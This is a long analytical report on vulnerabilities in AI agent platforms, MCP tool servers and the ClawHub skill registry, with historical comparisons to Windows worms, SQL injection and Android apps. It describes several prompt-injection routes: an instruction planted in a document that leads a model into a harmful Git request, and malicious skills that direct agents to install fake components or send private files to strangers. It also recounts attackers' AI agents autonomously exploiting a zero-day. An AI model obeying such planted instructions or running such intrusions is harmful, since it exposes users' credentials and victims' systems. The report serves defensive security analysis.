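Anthropic published several example servers for developers to use and copy. One lets an agent work with Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in it (CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145). An operator could limit the server to one project folder, but Kennedy explains that two of its functions never enforced the limit. In the third flaw, the server passed unchecked text from the caller to Git as options. Anthropic had fixed all three in releases from September and December 2025, and it removed the function that created new projects.

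An attacker without access to the server could lead the model to make the harmful request by planting an instruction in a document. Cyata's full attack also needed the example Filesystem server, which lets an agent read and write files, so two servers that each looked harmless could together put a user at risk.

The Filesystem server also failed to enforce its folder limits. It accepted folders outside the permitted one if their names began with the permitted folder's name (CVE-2025-53110, severity 7.3), and it followed links that led outside (CVE-2025-53109, severity 8.4). A release in July 2025 fixed both. These are classic path traversal flaws, and because developers copy example code, each mistake could spread to servers that nobody scans.

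MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing tool servers, ran a helper on the developer's computer that accepted commands without a login. A malicious web page could therefore send it commands through the browser (CVE-2025-49596, severity 9.4). Inspector version 0.14.1, released on June 13, 2025, added a login token and a check on where each request comes from. Paperclip's local mode and OpenClaw's gateway had similar flaws.

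The program mcp-remote lets AI applications that support only local servers connect to remote ones. A flaw in it allowed a malicious server to run commands on the user's computer (CVE-2025-6514, severity 9.6). During login, the remote server tells mcp-remote which web page to open, and mcp-remote passed that address to the operating system without checking it. Or Peles of JFrog found the flaw, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. Kumar cites more than 437,000 downloads, but that count can include repeat downloads by the same person or automated system.

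Attackers used a flaw (CVE-2026-33032, severity 9.8) in nginx-ui, a control panel for web servers whose developers had added an MCP interface. One of the interface's functions required no login and relied on a list of permitted network addresses. The list was empty by default, which the program treated as permission for everyone. A fix came out on March 15, 2026. Commit reports that more than 2,600 installations were exposed.

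### Is MCP's way of starting programs unsafe by design?

A client starts a local tool server by running a command stored in the client's configuration. In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this design is itself a vulnerability, because the official developer kits run whatever command they receive. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* quotes the company calling it a "critical, systemic vulnerability" that put up to 200,000 servers at risk. Commit lists more than ten resulting CVEs in products including the code editor Windsurf and the agent builder Flowise.

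According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behavior expected. Anthropic's view is that the developers of each application must control which commands reach the launcher. This argument is close to Anyscale's defense of Ray and has the same merit. A local server can be any program, so the launcher can't distinguish a legitimate command from a malicious one. When a laptop's owner writes the configuration, an attacker who can change it has usually broken into the laptop already.

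The argument is weaker for web platforms, where outsiders may be able to influence the configuration. Bifrost's missing login let them do this, though changing MCP would not have fixed the login. But when more than ten CVEs trace to the same launcher, a safeguard in the shared code would protect more people than separate fixes.

It is harder to say what the safeguard should be. A list of permitted programs may not be enough, because some of those programs can download and run others, as OpenClaw's maintainers learned with their command filter. The consent rule of November 2025 helps when a person is sitting at the computer, but does little on a server where nobody sees the prompt. A better default would be for the developer kits to start only servers that an administrator registered during setup, and to make developers opt in to anything looser.

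OX estimates that 200,000 installations contain the launcher. The launcher is dangerous only where an outsider can reach the configuration, and nobody has published a count of such installations. The decision is no longer Anthropic's alone, because the company donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An attacker doesn't need a bug to harm an agent's owner if the owner installs a malicious add-on. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that a skill's instructions can direct the agent to run scripts packaged with the skill, using the agent's permissions.

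When OpenClaw became popular, ClawHub checked very little before it published a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than one week old. According to *SoK* (2026), the registry at first had no digital signatures to prove where a skill came from, no review of the other software a skill relied on, and no automatic scanning.

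Koi Security began an audit in late January 2026 and announced on February 1 that it had found a coordinated campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. The attackers gave their skills names resembling those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% included instructions for the user or the agent to install a fake "required" component first. Criminals used this trick long before AI agents existed, but agents make it easier because they may carry out the installation as an ordinary step in a task.

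Published counts of the malicious skills differ:

- Koi found 341 among 2,857 skills, or 12%, and later raised the number to 824 as the registry grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).
- By February 5, the Chinese security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts. *SkillGate* (2026) puts this at roughly 20% of the skills listed.
- *SoK* gives a malicious share of 36.8%. That matches the share of skills in which the security company Snyk found a flaw of any severity, so it probably includes many that were merely careless.

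These figures count uploads, and there were far fewer attackers. One account published 677 of Antiy's 1,184 skills, and two accounts published 81% of those in *MalSkillBench*. ClawHub could have stopped much of the campaign by limiting how many skills a new account may publish. The number of victims is unknown, and the download counts don't help estimate it because they are inflated.

ClawHub now shows each skill's version history and a summary of security scans. The scans come from VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware; a tool that reads the code for suspicious patterns; and SkillSpector, which is designed for skills. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the scanners gave conflicting results for 38% of the skills that all three had examined (23,702 of 61,990). Some disagreement is natural because, for example, a skill can tell an agent in plain English to send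 a private file to a stranger without containing any malware for VirusTotal to recognize. But a user who sees conflicting results still has to decide whether to install the skill, usually without help from other users, because 78% of skills have no stars or comments.

### What other registries do

MCP servers are hard to vet because they can change after a user installs them. The official registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan compared versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. About half had changed their description, software package or network address between versions. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but its address moved to a different host. Many of these were surely ordinary changes of hosting company, but a user could not tell them from a hijacking because the protocol does not notify clients of such moves.

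In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a package that sent email for agents, began secretly copying every message to an outside address. Its earlier versions had been harmless, so it would have passed a check when it was first published.

Review before publication has not worked especially well either. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) tested the vetting at three popular MCP directories by uploading malicious test servers, and found it inadequate. OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way of connecting a model to outside services, before listing them in its store. But in March 2024 the company Salt Security reported login flaws in several plugins and in ChatGPT's own installation process, which did not check that the user approving a plugin had asked for it. OpenAI closed the plugin system the following month.

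VirusTotal (2025) recommends treating MCP servers like browser extensions and requiring each to have a digital signature and a fixed version. Browser makers also limit each extension to the permissions it declares and can disable a malicious one remotely. A skill, however, usually has all the permissions of the agent that runs it, and removing it from ClawHub presumably leaves the installed copies in place.

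The closest comparison is npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where anyone can publish. It has had more than a decade to develop signatures and malware detection, but attackers still take over publishers' accounts. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Malware in Open Source Ecosystems Becomes Largest Threat to Supply Chains*, on research by Endor Labs, reports that 92% of known npm account takeovers happened in 2025. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Open-Source Software Malware Surging* (2026), only 14% of previously compromised packages use Trusted Publishing, which lets developers publish without a long-lived password that someone could steal.

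Still, nobody can replace the contents of an npm version after publication, so a user who stays on a checked version keeps the same code. This protects users of local tool servers too. MCP's registry can't offer the same protection for remote servers, because their operators can change what the tools do at any time without publishing a new version, and the registry doesn't record what the tools do.

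## Is AI software worse than other software, or only searched harder?

Both explanations are partly right. Published flaws in AI software are more severe on average than those in other software, partly because many AI products can run commands and lack basic permission checks. But researchers have also searched AI software unusually hard, and one project, PraisonAI, accounts for about a third of the AI flaws in the best comparison available. Nobody has shown that AI software is worse than other software of the same age. Attackers seem less interested in AI software than researchers are, since AI products account for only about one in eighteen of the flaws newly known to have been used in attacks in the first half of 2026.

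### Which flaws turn up

Shifat and colleagues collected 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories carried 99 different CWE labels, and a single advisory can have several. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, followed by unsafe deserialization and general command injection with 22 each. Path traversal was sixth with 18.

Unsurprisingly, none of these labels was new, because they come from a list that mostly predates language models, and whoever publishes an advisory picks the nearest fit. To look for what the labels miss, two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories and sorted them by another list, the ten main risks that the nonprofit OWASP has identified for language model applications. Prompt injection played a part in 18, and in 20 the software had given the model more power than it needed. The underlying bug was usually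 conventional, and the model was one way to reach it.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tried to count the flaws that nobody can exploit without a model. Five researchers studied 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components by hand to see how an attack would proceed. The model had to take part in only 41 (1.4%). That share rises to 35% (41 of 116) if the total excludes the 2,772 flaws that the researchers judged to have nothing to do with language models. The estimate of 3% for OpenClaw and the 18 in 100 from Shifat and colleagues both lie between 1.4% and 35%.

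Such flaws are rare, but 21 of the 41 are critical. AI code-repair tools fixed this kind of flaw less often than conventional ones.

Shifat and colleagues identified flaws in AI software but had no comparison group, so their study can't show whether other software has fewer.

### AI packages against the rest of Python

A comparison exists for Python, the language developers use for most AI tools. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* analyzes all 1,352 non-withdrawn advisories that GitHub reviewed for Python packages between January and June 2026. Costa wrote the study for Safety, a company that sells vulnerability data and benefits if readers find the results alarming. But the advisories are public, and the study gives enough numbers for others to check the main claims.

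| Group | Advisories | High or critical | Most common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and language model tools | 347 | 71% | Path traversal 12%, missing authorization 12%, access to another user's records 9%, SSRF 9% |
| Web applications and frameworks | 160 | 40% | Cross-site scripting 15%, information exposure 11%, SSRF 8% |
| Everything else | 845 | 46% | Path traversal 13%, SSRF 7%, cross-site scripting 6% |

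Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser. In the two groups without AI combined, 45% of advisories are rated high or critical. The AI share of all advisories rose from 16% in January to 34% in June.

About a third of the AI flaws involve access control, where the software failed to check a caller's identity or let one user reach another's data. Shifat and colleagues instead found that injection and deserialization flaws were the most common. The results most likely differ because the two studies cover different software. Open WebUI has the most advisories in Costa's data, with 78. It is a web application that lets many people share one server, so it needs permission checks in far more places than a library that developers build into their own programs.

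For the same reason, "everything else" is a poor comparison group for agent platforms. It consists largely of libraries and programs that read files. A PDF-reading library, for example, doesn't need a login, so a missing login can't be a security bug in it.

Costa also checked whether careless reports inflated the count of AI advisories. Of the 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most advisories, 250 named a fixed version, and all 261 had a technical description of reasonable length. This is good evidence that the advisories describe real flaws. It is weaker evidence for the severity gap, because Costa checked the documentation but did not rescore the flaws. Two advisories for nearly the same PraisonAI default received scores 2.5 points apart, so rescoring could change the percentages.

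### Taking PraisonAI out

PraisonAI has 120 of the 347 AI advisories, spread over three packages, and 83% of those advisories are rated high or critical. The project published 38 on June 18 alone. Costa redid the monthly count without PraisonAI and found that AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects. Costa didn't recalculate the study's other headline figures this way, but the published numbers allow a rough correction.

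| Measure | With PraisonAI | Without PraisonAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisories, of all advisories | 347 of 1,352 | 227 of 1,232 |
| AI share, January to June | 26% | 18% |
| AI advisories with a high or critical rating | 71% | about 65% |
| AI share in June | 34% | 22% at most |

The last row is calculated from three of Costa's numbers. PraisonAI had at least 38 advisories in June and other AI projects had 47, for a total of at least 85. If these were 34% of all advisories that month, there were at least 250 overall, including at least 165 unrelated to AI. Without PraisonAI, the AI share is therefore 47 of 212, or lower if PraisonAI published more than 38.

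The correction changes the findings on growth more than those on severity. Assuming PraisonAI had few advisories in January, the number of AI advisories still nearly tripled, but advisories for other Python software roughly doubled over the same months. The AI share therefore rose modestly, from 16% to about 20%.

The severity gap is more robust. In AI software, 65% of advisories are rated high or critical, still 20 percentage points above the rest. The share is also about 65% in Shifat and colleagues' older set, which predates PraisonAI's bursts of 2026.

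Costa gives the types of flaw only for the AI group as a whole, so the published numbers can't be corrected for any influence PraisonAI's auditors had on the finding that a third of the flaws concern permissions. Open WebUI and PraisonAI together make up 57% of the AI group, and five projects make up 75%. The figures therefore describe a few heavily examined projects better than AI software in general.

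### The case that counts follow attention

A count of published flaws depends on how many flaws exist, how hard people look for them, and how many of their findings the maintainers publish. The last two can change quickly while the software stays the same.

Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, the threat research unit of the network equipment company Cisco. Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026, then published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Its products can't have become ten times worse over one summer. Across all software, the number of published CVEs rose 105% in a year. Talos attributes this general surge to AI models searching old code, and expects it to level off once they have worked through that code.

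AI projects attract extra searching for several reasons:

- Some people are paid to do it. Ma and colleagues took their list of 230 components from Huntr, a platform that pays rewards specifically for flaws in AI software.
- Many of the projects are open source, so an outsider can examine the code with an AI tool without asking anyone.
- A flaw in an AI product gets more press than the same flaw in a billing program. Many of the companies that found the flaws in earlier sections also sell protection for AI systems.

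PraisonAI is probably an example of concentrated searching. Costa notes that many of its advisories follow the same pattern, tracing an outsider's input through the code line by line, and concludes that somebody audited the project systematically. The records don't show whether the audit used AI.

Disclosure practices also affect how many flaws a project appears to have. PraisonAI published and fixed all 120 of its flaws, while a project that fixed the same flaws without disclosing them would have a clean record. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, had reported 23,019 findings, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced only 126 of them to published CVEs. Counting CVEs would also miss a larger share of flaws in AI software, because 20% of Costa's AI advisories have no CVE number, compared with 10%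 of the rest. Safety has a commercial reason to stress this difference, since it sells a database that includes flaws without CVE numbers, but the difference is easy to verify.

Attention alone can't explain everything, because an auditor can't find a missing login in a program that has one. Costa's data include two mature packages that researchers have examined closely. The aiohttp library, which sends and receives web requests, had 29 advisories, 3% of them rated high or critical. The pypdf library, which reads PDF files, had 26, none of them that severe. Django, a framework for building websites that has been public since 2005, had 16 advisories. If searching hard turned up severe flaws in any software, it should have turned up more of them in aiohttp and pypdf.

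The gap could also come from the software's age or the work it does. Researchers presumably found the worst flaws in Django long ago, so what turns up now is what earlier searches missed, whereas nobody had searched PraisonAI thoroughly before. A mistake in a PDF reader usually crashes the program, but a mistake in an agent framework may let a stranger run commands, so equally careful developers would end up with more severe flaws in the agent framework. Its users still need better protection because the product can do more damage.

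### The honeymoon effect

The age of software affects the discovery of security flaws less simply than one might expect. If these flaws behaved like ordinary bugs, people would find them fastest just after release, when the most remain. Sandy Clark and colleagues tested this in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), using up to a decade of data for popular operating systems, server programs and desktop applications. They compared the time from a version's release to its first published vulnerability with the time between that vulnerability and the next ones.

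The first vulnerability in a program typically took longer to find than those that followed. Clark and colleagues called this quiet period the honeymoon. They attribute it to the time attackers and researchers need to learn how a program works, after which they find further flaws quickly. Clark and colleagues concluded that, early in a product's life, outside factors such as familiarity affect the rate of discovery much more than code quality does. Reused code shortened the honeymoon because people already knew its weaknesses.

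OpenClaw fits this pattern well. It had two quiet months, then many advisories once it became famous. The code had surely not become much worse in those weeks, but many more people were reading it. ServiceNow's chatbot is a case of reuse, because its AI agents inherited the login arrangements of an older interface.

The honeymoon effect makes both high and low advisory counts hard to interpret. A burst of advisories may mean that researchers have finally learned how a product works, and an agent platform with no advisories may still be in its honeymoon. Agent platforms probably have shorter honeymoons than the software Clark and colleagues studied, because their flaws are so familiar. Someone can check a new product for a missing login without knowing much about how it works.

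### Why nobody has a rate

The obvious remedy is to divide the number of flaws by something, but the usual choices don't work.

Calculating flaws per user requires a count of users, which is hard to get because people install most agent platforms on their own machines and no central service records them. GitHub stars and download counts are poor substitutes. Even with an exact count, a popular program would look safer merely because it is popular, since the number of flaws in a program doesn't grow with its number of users.

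Flaws per line of code is a more sensible measure, and software engineers have long used it for ordinary bugs. But a project such as OpenClaw receives hundreds of code changes a day, so its line count depends on the date. AI tools can also produce long code for a simple task, which would lower the rate without making the software safer. Neither measure accounts for how hard people have searched. If two programs have 100 flaws each, and auditors spend a year on one and an afternoon on the other, the published rates will differ greatly.

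A fair comparison would have to control for how hard people searched for flaws. One way is to pair each AI project with a similar project that doesn't involve AI. Langflow might be paired with a tool for building ordinary business workflows that appeared at about the same time, has a similar number of users, accepts network connections and runs code that its users write. The same auditors would spend the same number of hours on each project, and someone who didn't know which project a flaw came from would score it. The auditors would count a repeated mistake once, since maintainers differ in whether they publish one advisory or ten. Comparing Langflow with Django's first years would be easier but less fair, because far fewer people looked for flaws in 2005.

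Two independent audits of the same code would also allow an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total near 60. Together the teams found 50, so both missed about 10. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, but unlike advisory counts, it can be compared between projects.

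No study has compared AI software with other software on either how flawed it is or how hard it has been searched. The closest is Kraishan's study of tool servers, which adjusted for popularity and code size but compared the servers only with one another. A study that matched agent platforms with similar non-AI software would probably narrow the gap in bug severity without closing it, because the platforms would still run more code on behalf of outsiders than most of the software they were matched with.

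### How many of these flaws have attackers used?

Attacks are a useful check because criminals don't care about publicity for AI research. VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited flaws, keeps a wider list of them than CISA does. It added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, and 28 of those (6%) were in AI products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives higher counts for content management systems, the software behind many websites (163), devices at the edge of company networks (68) and operating systems (44).

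Langflow stands out among the AI attacks much as PraisonAI does among the AI advisories. By the dates Reiter and colleagues list, seven of the 28 exploited flaws were in Langflow. Attackers also exploited PraisonAI and OpenClaw, but not in proportion to their huge numbers of advisories. Langflow is a better target than either because people often leave it open to the internet, it runs Python by design, and its operators store valuable keys in it.

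CISA's KEV catalogue is harder to count because it doesn't mark entries as AI software, so any total depends on choosing products by name. By late November 2026 it held at least eight:

- Langflow had six entries.
- LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers, had at least one, from early September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).
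- MONAI Label, a server for annotating medical images, joined the list on November 23.

Seven of the eight date from 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the catalogue between January and November 27, so the seven are about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* also lists the makers of Ray, MLflow, Marimo, GPUStack and n8n, all AI tools or workflow programs with AI features, but it mixes CISA's list with other exploited flaws. If each of the five makers had two 2026 entries in CISA's catalogue, the AI share would be about 5%, close to VulnCheck's 6%.

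It is also unclear what counts as AI software. The September additions included Starlette, a general Python library for building web servers. Many AI servers depend on it, and so do many servers unrelated to AI.

CISA is also cautious about adding flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws on its decoy servers, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Attackers may be using a flaw even if it is absent from the catalogue.

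According to VulnCheck, the number of CVEs rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This supports the view that much of the recent growth in CVEs comes from harder searching. Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws (1.3%) that AI tools had discovered in software of every kind, which was no higher than the rate for other flaws. VulnCheck concluded that the evidence so far did not justify the alarm about AI discovery. However, its data stop in June, and an attack in September showed that attackers can also use AI to discover flaws.

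### The MONAI Label attack

MONAI Label is an open-source server that lets researchers and radiologists mark up medical scans with help from AI models. It isn't an agent platform, but it has had the same kinds of flaws. Its upload function allowed path traversal, and its login was off by default. Anyone who could reach it over a network could write files elsewhere on the machine and, in some setups, take control of it (CVE-2026-133968, severity 9.8). The maintainers say in their documentation that the server is not meant to be exposed to the internet, and Anyscale defended Ray the same way.

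In September 2026, attackers exploited the flaw, which their AI agents had found, before the public knew about it. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the account that Amazon's security team published on November 20. The attackers gave a group of agents a list of university servers in East Asia and one goal, to gain control of them, and the agents chose the methods.

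Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without getting in, and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another university's server without success. On the server running MONAI Label, they went from exploring the program to writing files in about 11 minutes. They gained full control in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Amazon believes the attackers entered a second university network the same way but has not confirmed it. Amazon links the attackers to China with moderate confidence, based mainly on the language of their instructions, their time settings and their choice of targets, but does not name a group or a government.

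Amazon knows all this because the attackers made an old mistake themselves, leaving the control panel of their agent framework open to the internet without a login. The panel held the complete record of their instructions and the agents' work.

The contrast between the targets is more informative than the 11 minutes. The agents failed when they guessed passwords and succeeded quickly where the software required no password. A login on by default would probably have stopped or at least slowed them. It would not have fully fixed the flaw, though. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) notes that an ordinary annotator's account was enough to exploit it on servers that did require a login.

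The latest version of MONAI Label dated from 2024, and few security researchers had a reason to study such specialized software. Its honeymoon had lasted about two years. Obscurity protects a program only while searching it for flaws takes a lot of effort, and in this case the attackers needed no expert in medical imaging and no prior knowledge of the program. If such searches become routine, flaws in little-known projects will matter almost as much as flaws in famous ones, and low advisory counts will be even weaker evidence that a program is secure.

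The repair repeated the order of events that had exposed Langflow's users in March:

- On October 19 the maintainers added a fix to the public source code. It keeps uploaded files inside the permitted folders.
- On November 18 they published the advisory, but there was still no fixed version to install.
- On November 22 they released version 0.8.6 with the fix.
- On November 23 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports. Federal agencies had three days to act.
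- On November 25 version 0.8.8 closed two more critical flaws in the same server.

For 34 days, anyone could work out the flaw by reading the fix in the source code, while ordinary users had no update to install. Suriq warns that updating does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so operators of exposed servers also need to look for signs of earlier access.

### Severe flaws without known victims

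Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. Microsoft's missing login in Azure AI Foundry scored 10.0, the maximum, and ServiceNow's shared secret scored 9.3, but neither has known victims. Attackers did use a Langflow flaw that scored 8.4. The scores don't account for how many vulnerable copies attackers can reach or what they would gain from them.

The main difference is probably who installs the fix. Microsoft and ServiceNow had repaired all or most of the vulnerable copies themselves by the time outsiders learned of the flaws. Each operator of Langflow or MONAI Label has to install a new version, if one exists. Attackers can also read the source code of open-source projects, but not that of Microsoft's cloud.

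If this is right, an old flaw in a cloud product does less harm than the same flaw in software that people install themselves, even if the cloud company was just as careless. But an attacker who found such a flaw before Microsoft did could have reached many customers at once. The lack of known victims may also reflect gaps in the logs. At ServiceNow, nobody could tell an impostor from an employee from the conversation logs.

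For software that people install themselves, it can take a long time to learn whether attackers will exploit a flaw. Among the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, and 11% had been public for more than four years. Most of PraisonAI's 120 advisories are less than a year old, and servers that still run old versions remain vulnerable to the flaws they describe.

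## Did earlier platform shifts go the same way, and what ended the pattern?

Windows on the internet, web applications, smartphones and connected devices all followed a similar pattern. In each case, a flaw that specialists understood spread to a very large number of machines or users before the software changed, and the change took between three years and more than a decade. The best results came when a supplier changed a default or built tools that made unsafe code hard to write, while patches, warnings and memos did less. These four shifts are well known partly because they went badly, so they are poor evidence that every new platform must go the same way.

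### Windows on the internet

Around 2000, homes and offices began leaving their Windows computers connected to the internet all day. Programmers had written much of the software for isolated machines and office networks, and some of its services accepted messages from anyone who could reach them. Buffer overflows became a widespread problem. In a buffer overflow, a program copies too much data into a block of memory, and the excess can make the computer run an attacker's code. The flaw was already well known because a famous internet worm had used it in 1988.

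Three worms show how far it reached. Microsoft had published a patch before each of them.

| Worm | Began | Time since the patch | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | About three weeks | More than 359,000 in under 14 hours |
| Slammer | January 2003 | About six months | At least 75,000, most within 10 minutes |
| Blaster | August 2003 | About four weeks | At least 100,000 |

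The figure for Code Red comes from *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001), which counted the machines that tried to contact unused internet addresses. The worm even infected Microsoft's update site. *Code-Red*, a later paper by Moore, Shannon and claffy, put the cost at more than $2.6 billion. Slammer did no deliberate damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists canceled flights and failed cash machines among the results. The Blaster figure comes from *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005). It must be far too low if *Win32/Blaster* (Braverman, 2005) is right that Blaster reached more computers than any earlier malicious software.

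Bill Gates responded to the early attacks on January 15, 2002, with a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" Microsoft's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. Gates told staff that when choosing between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security", and that products should be secure "right out of the box". The Register pointed out that the change he praised as an example, to the Outlook email program, had taken years of public embarrassment. A week later, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that Microsoft would have to earn trust and that progress would be hard to measure.

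The memo could not fix software that customers already had. Slammer struck a year later through a Microsoft database product released before the memo. Blaster struck Windows XP, which had gone on sale in October 2001. XP had a built-in firewall, a program that blocks unwanted connections from outside, but Microsoft had left it off by default. eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* reports that the firewall would have protected XP users from Blaster, but that many never noticed it and that it interfered with ordinary tasks when turned on.

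Within days of the Blaster worm, Microsoft decided to turn on the Windows XP firewall by default. Bekker (2003), in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*, quotes Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security strategy, defending the original setting as "probably the right decision when we shipped XP". Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of the company, noted that Microsoft had never before changed the defaults of an existing product. The update that turned the firewall on, Service Pack 2, was due in 2003 and came out in August 2004, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Roll Out XP SP2 in August* (2004). That was three years after Code Red, and for most of that time XP machines had the firewall installed but turned off by default. Microsoft (2004) expected to deliver the update to about 100 million PCs within two months through automatic updates.

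It is harder to say how much the default helped. Microsoft claimed in 2005 that users of the update were 13 to 15 times less likely to catch some of the most common malicious programs (Internet News, *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?*, 2005). But people who installed it were also more likely to install patches, so the firewall can't account for the whole difference. Naraine's *Sasser* (2005) describes a year without a major network worm and a dispute about why. Microsoft credited the firewall, automatic updates and antivirus software. Marc Maiffret of the security company eEye said that criminals had lost interest, because a noisy worm makes people patch the machines that criminals want to keep using. Both explanations could be true. By late 2009, Microsoft's cleaning tool was removing malware from 21.7 of every 1,000 XP machines it checked that had the older Service Pack 1, against 1.4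 for the 64-bit editions of Windows 7 and the latest Vista (eWeek, *Microsoft's Security Report Finds Enterprises Vulnerable to Worms*). That gap also reflects many other improvements and the kind of owner who still ran an eight-year-old system.

The old flaw persisted. More than two years after Blaster, Microsoft was still removing 500 to 800 copies of the worm a day (Naraine 2005, *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*). In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through Windows file sharing about two months after a patch came out.

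### Web applications

In the second half of the 1990s, websites began building pages from databases in response to each visitor, instead of serving only fixed pages. Developers commonly pasted the visitor's words into the database query, which allowed SQL injection. eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) dates the first public description to an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on December 25, 1998. Jeff Forristal wrote the article as Rain Forest Puppy and later discussed the discovery in eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). SQL injection was newer than the buffer overflow, but it worked the same way as an older flaw, injection into operating system commands.

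Criminals took about ten years to use it on a large scale. After they automated it, attacks in a single year reportedly compromised more than half a million websites, according to the Pwnie Awards, which are annual security prizes.

The best early measurement is in Grossman's *WhiteHat Website Security Statistics Report* (2007). WhiteHat tested hundreds of its customers' websites between January 2006 and July 2007 and found SQL injection in one in five. Grossman thought the true share was higher, because the tests missed sites that hid their error messages. By 2012, 14 years after Forristal's article, WhiteHat's figure had fallen by about two-thirds to 7%, according to Grossman in Datamation's *86% of Websites Have at Least One Security Vulnerability*. These customers were paying someone to find their flaws, so other websites probably improved less. Veracode, which scans its customers' code,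 found SQL injection in around 30% of applications year after year.

The usual remedy is the prepared statement, which keeps query and data apart. Java programmers had it from 1997, before the *Phrack* article, and the popular MySQL database added it in 2004, according to CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). But the old way of writing queries still worked, appeared in the tutorials and looked simpler. A large program may also contain hundreds of queries, and one unsafe query is enough to make a website vulnerable.

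Google went further and made the unsafe form impossible for most of its programmers to write. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* explains how this works inside the company:

1. The functions that send queries to the database refuse ordinary text. They accept only a special type of value.
2. A programmer can create a value of that type only with approved building functions, which take text from the program's own source code or another trusted place.
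3. The building functions have no way to add arbitrary text, so visitors' words must travel separately as data.
4. If a programmer tries to paste in a visitor's words anyway, the program won't compile.

Google reports that SQL injection is now "essentially a nonissue" in its internal code. It used the same method against cross-site scripting, which had turned up dozens of times a year in each large application such as Gmail. The total across all applications built on the new frameworks is now in the low single digits. Training and after-the-fact scanning had not achieved these reductions at Google. A small team maintains the tools for many thousands of developers. These are the company's own figures, and Google has unusual control because it can decide which functions its programmers may use.

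SQL injection is still common elsewhere. CISA and the FBI issued their alert after attacks on a file-transfer product affected thousands of organizations. The alert notes that security specialists had called the flaw "unforgivable" since at least 2007. TrendAI's reviewers also found it in tool servers.

### Smartphones

Smartphones brought apps from hundreds of thousands of developers, many of them new to network programming, onto devices that people used on public Wi-Fi. When an app opens an encrypted connection, it should check the server's certificate, a digital document that shows who the server is. If it skips the check, someone on the same network can pose as the user's bank and read what the app sends, despite the encryption. Security engineers had understood this since the first encrypted websites of the 1990s.

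Fahl and colleagues (2012), in *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*, examined 13,500 popular free apps. In 1,074 of them (8%), they found code that could leave connections open to an impostor. They then tested 100 of the apps by hand and broke into the connections of 41, capturing logins for bank, payment and email accounts. Those 41 apps had between 39.5 million and 185 million installations combined, according to Google's download ranges.

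Unlike the Windows firewall, Android had a safe default. It checked certificates unless a developer wrote code to stop it. When Fahl's group later interviewed developers, many said they had turned off the check to test an app against their own server, which had no proper certificate, and had forgotten to turn it back on. Others had copied the code from an online forum to get rid of an error message. Android's safe default gave developers no convenient way to do something they legitimately needed to do.

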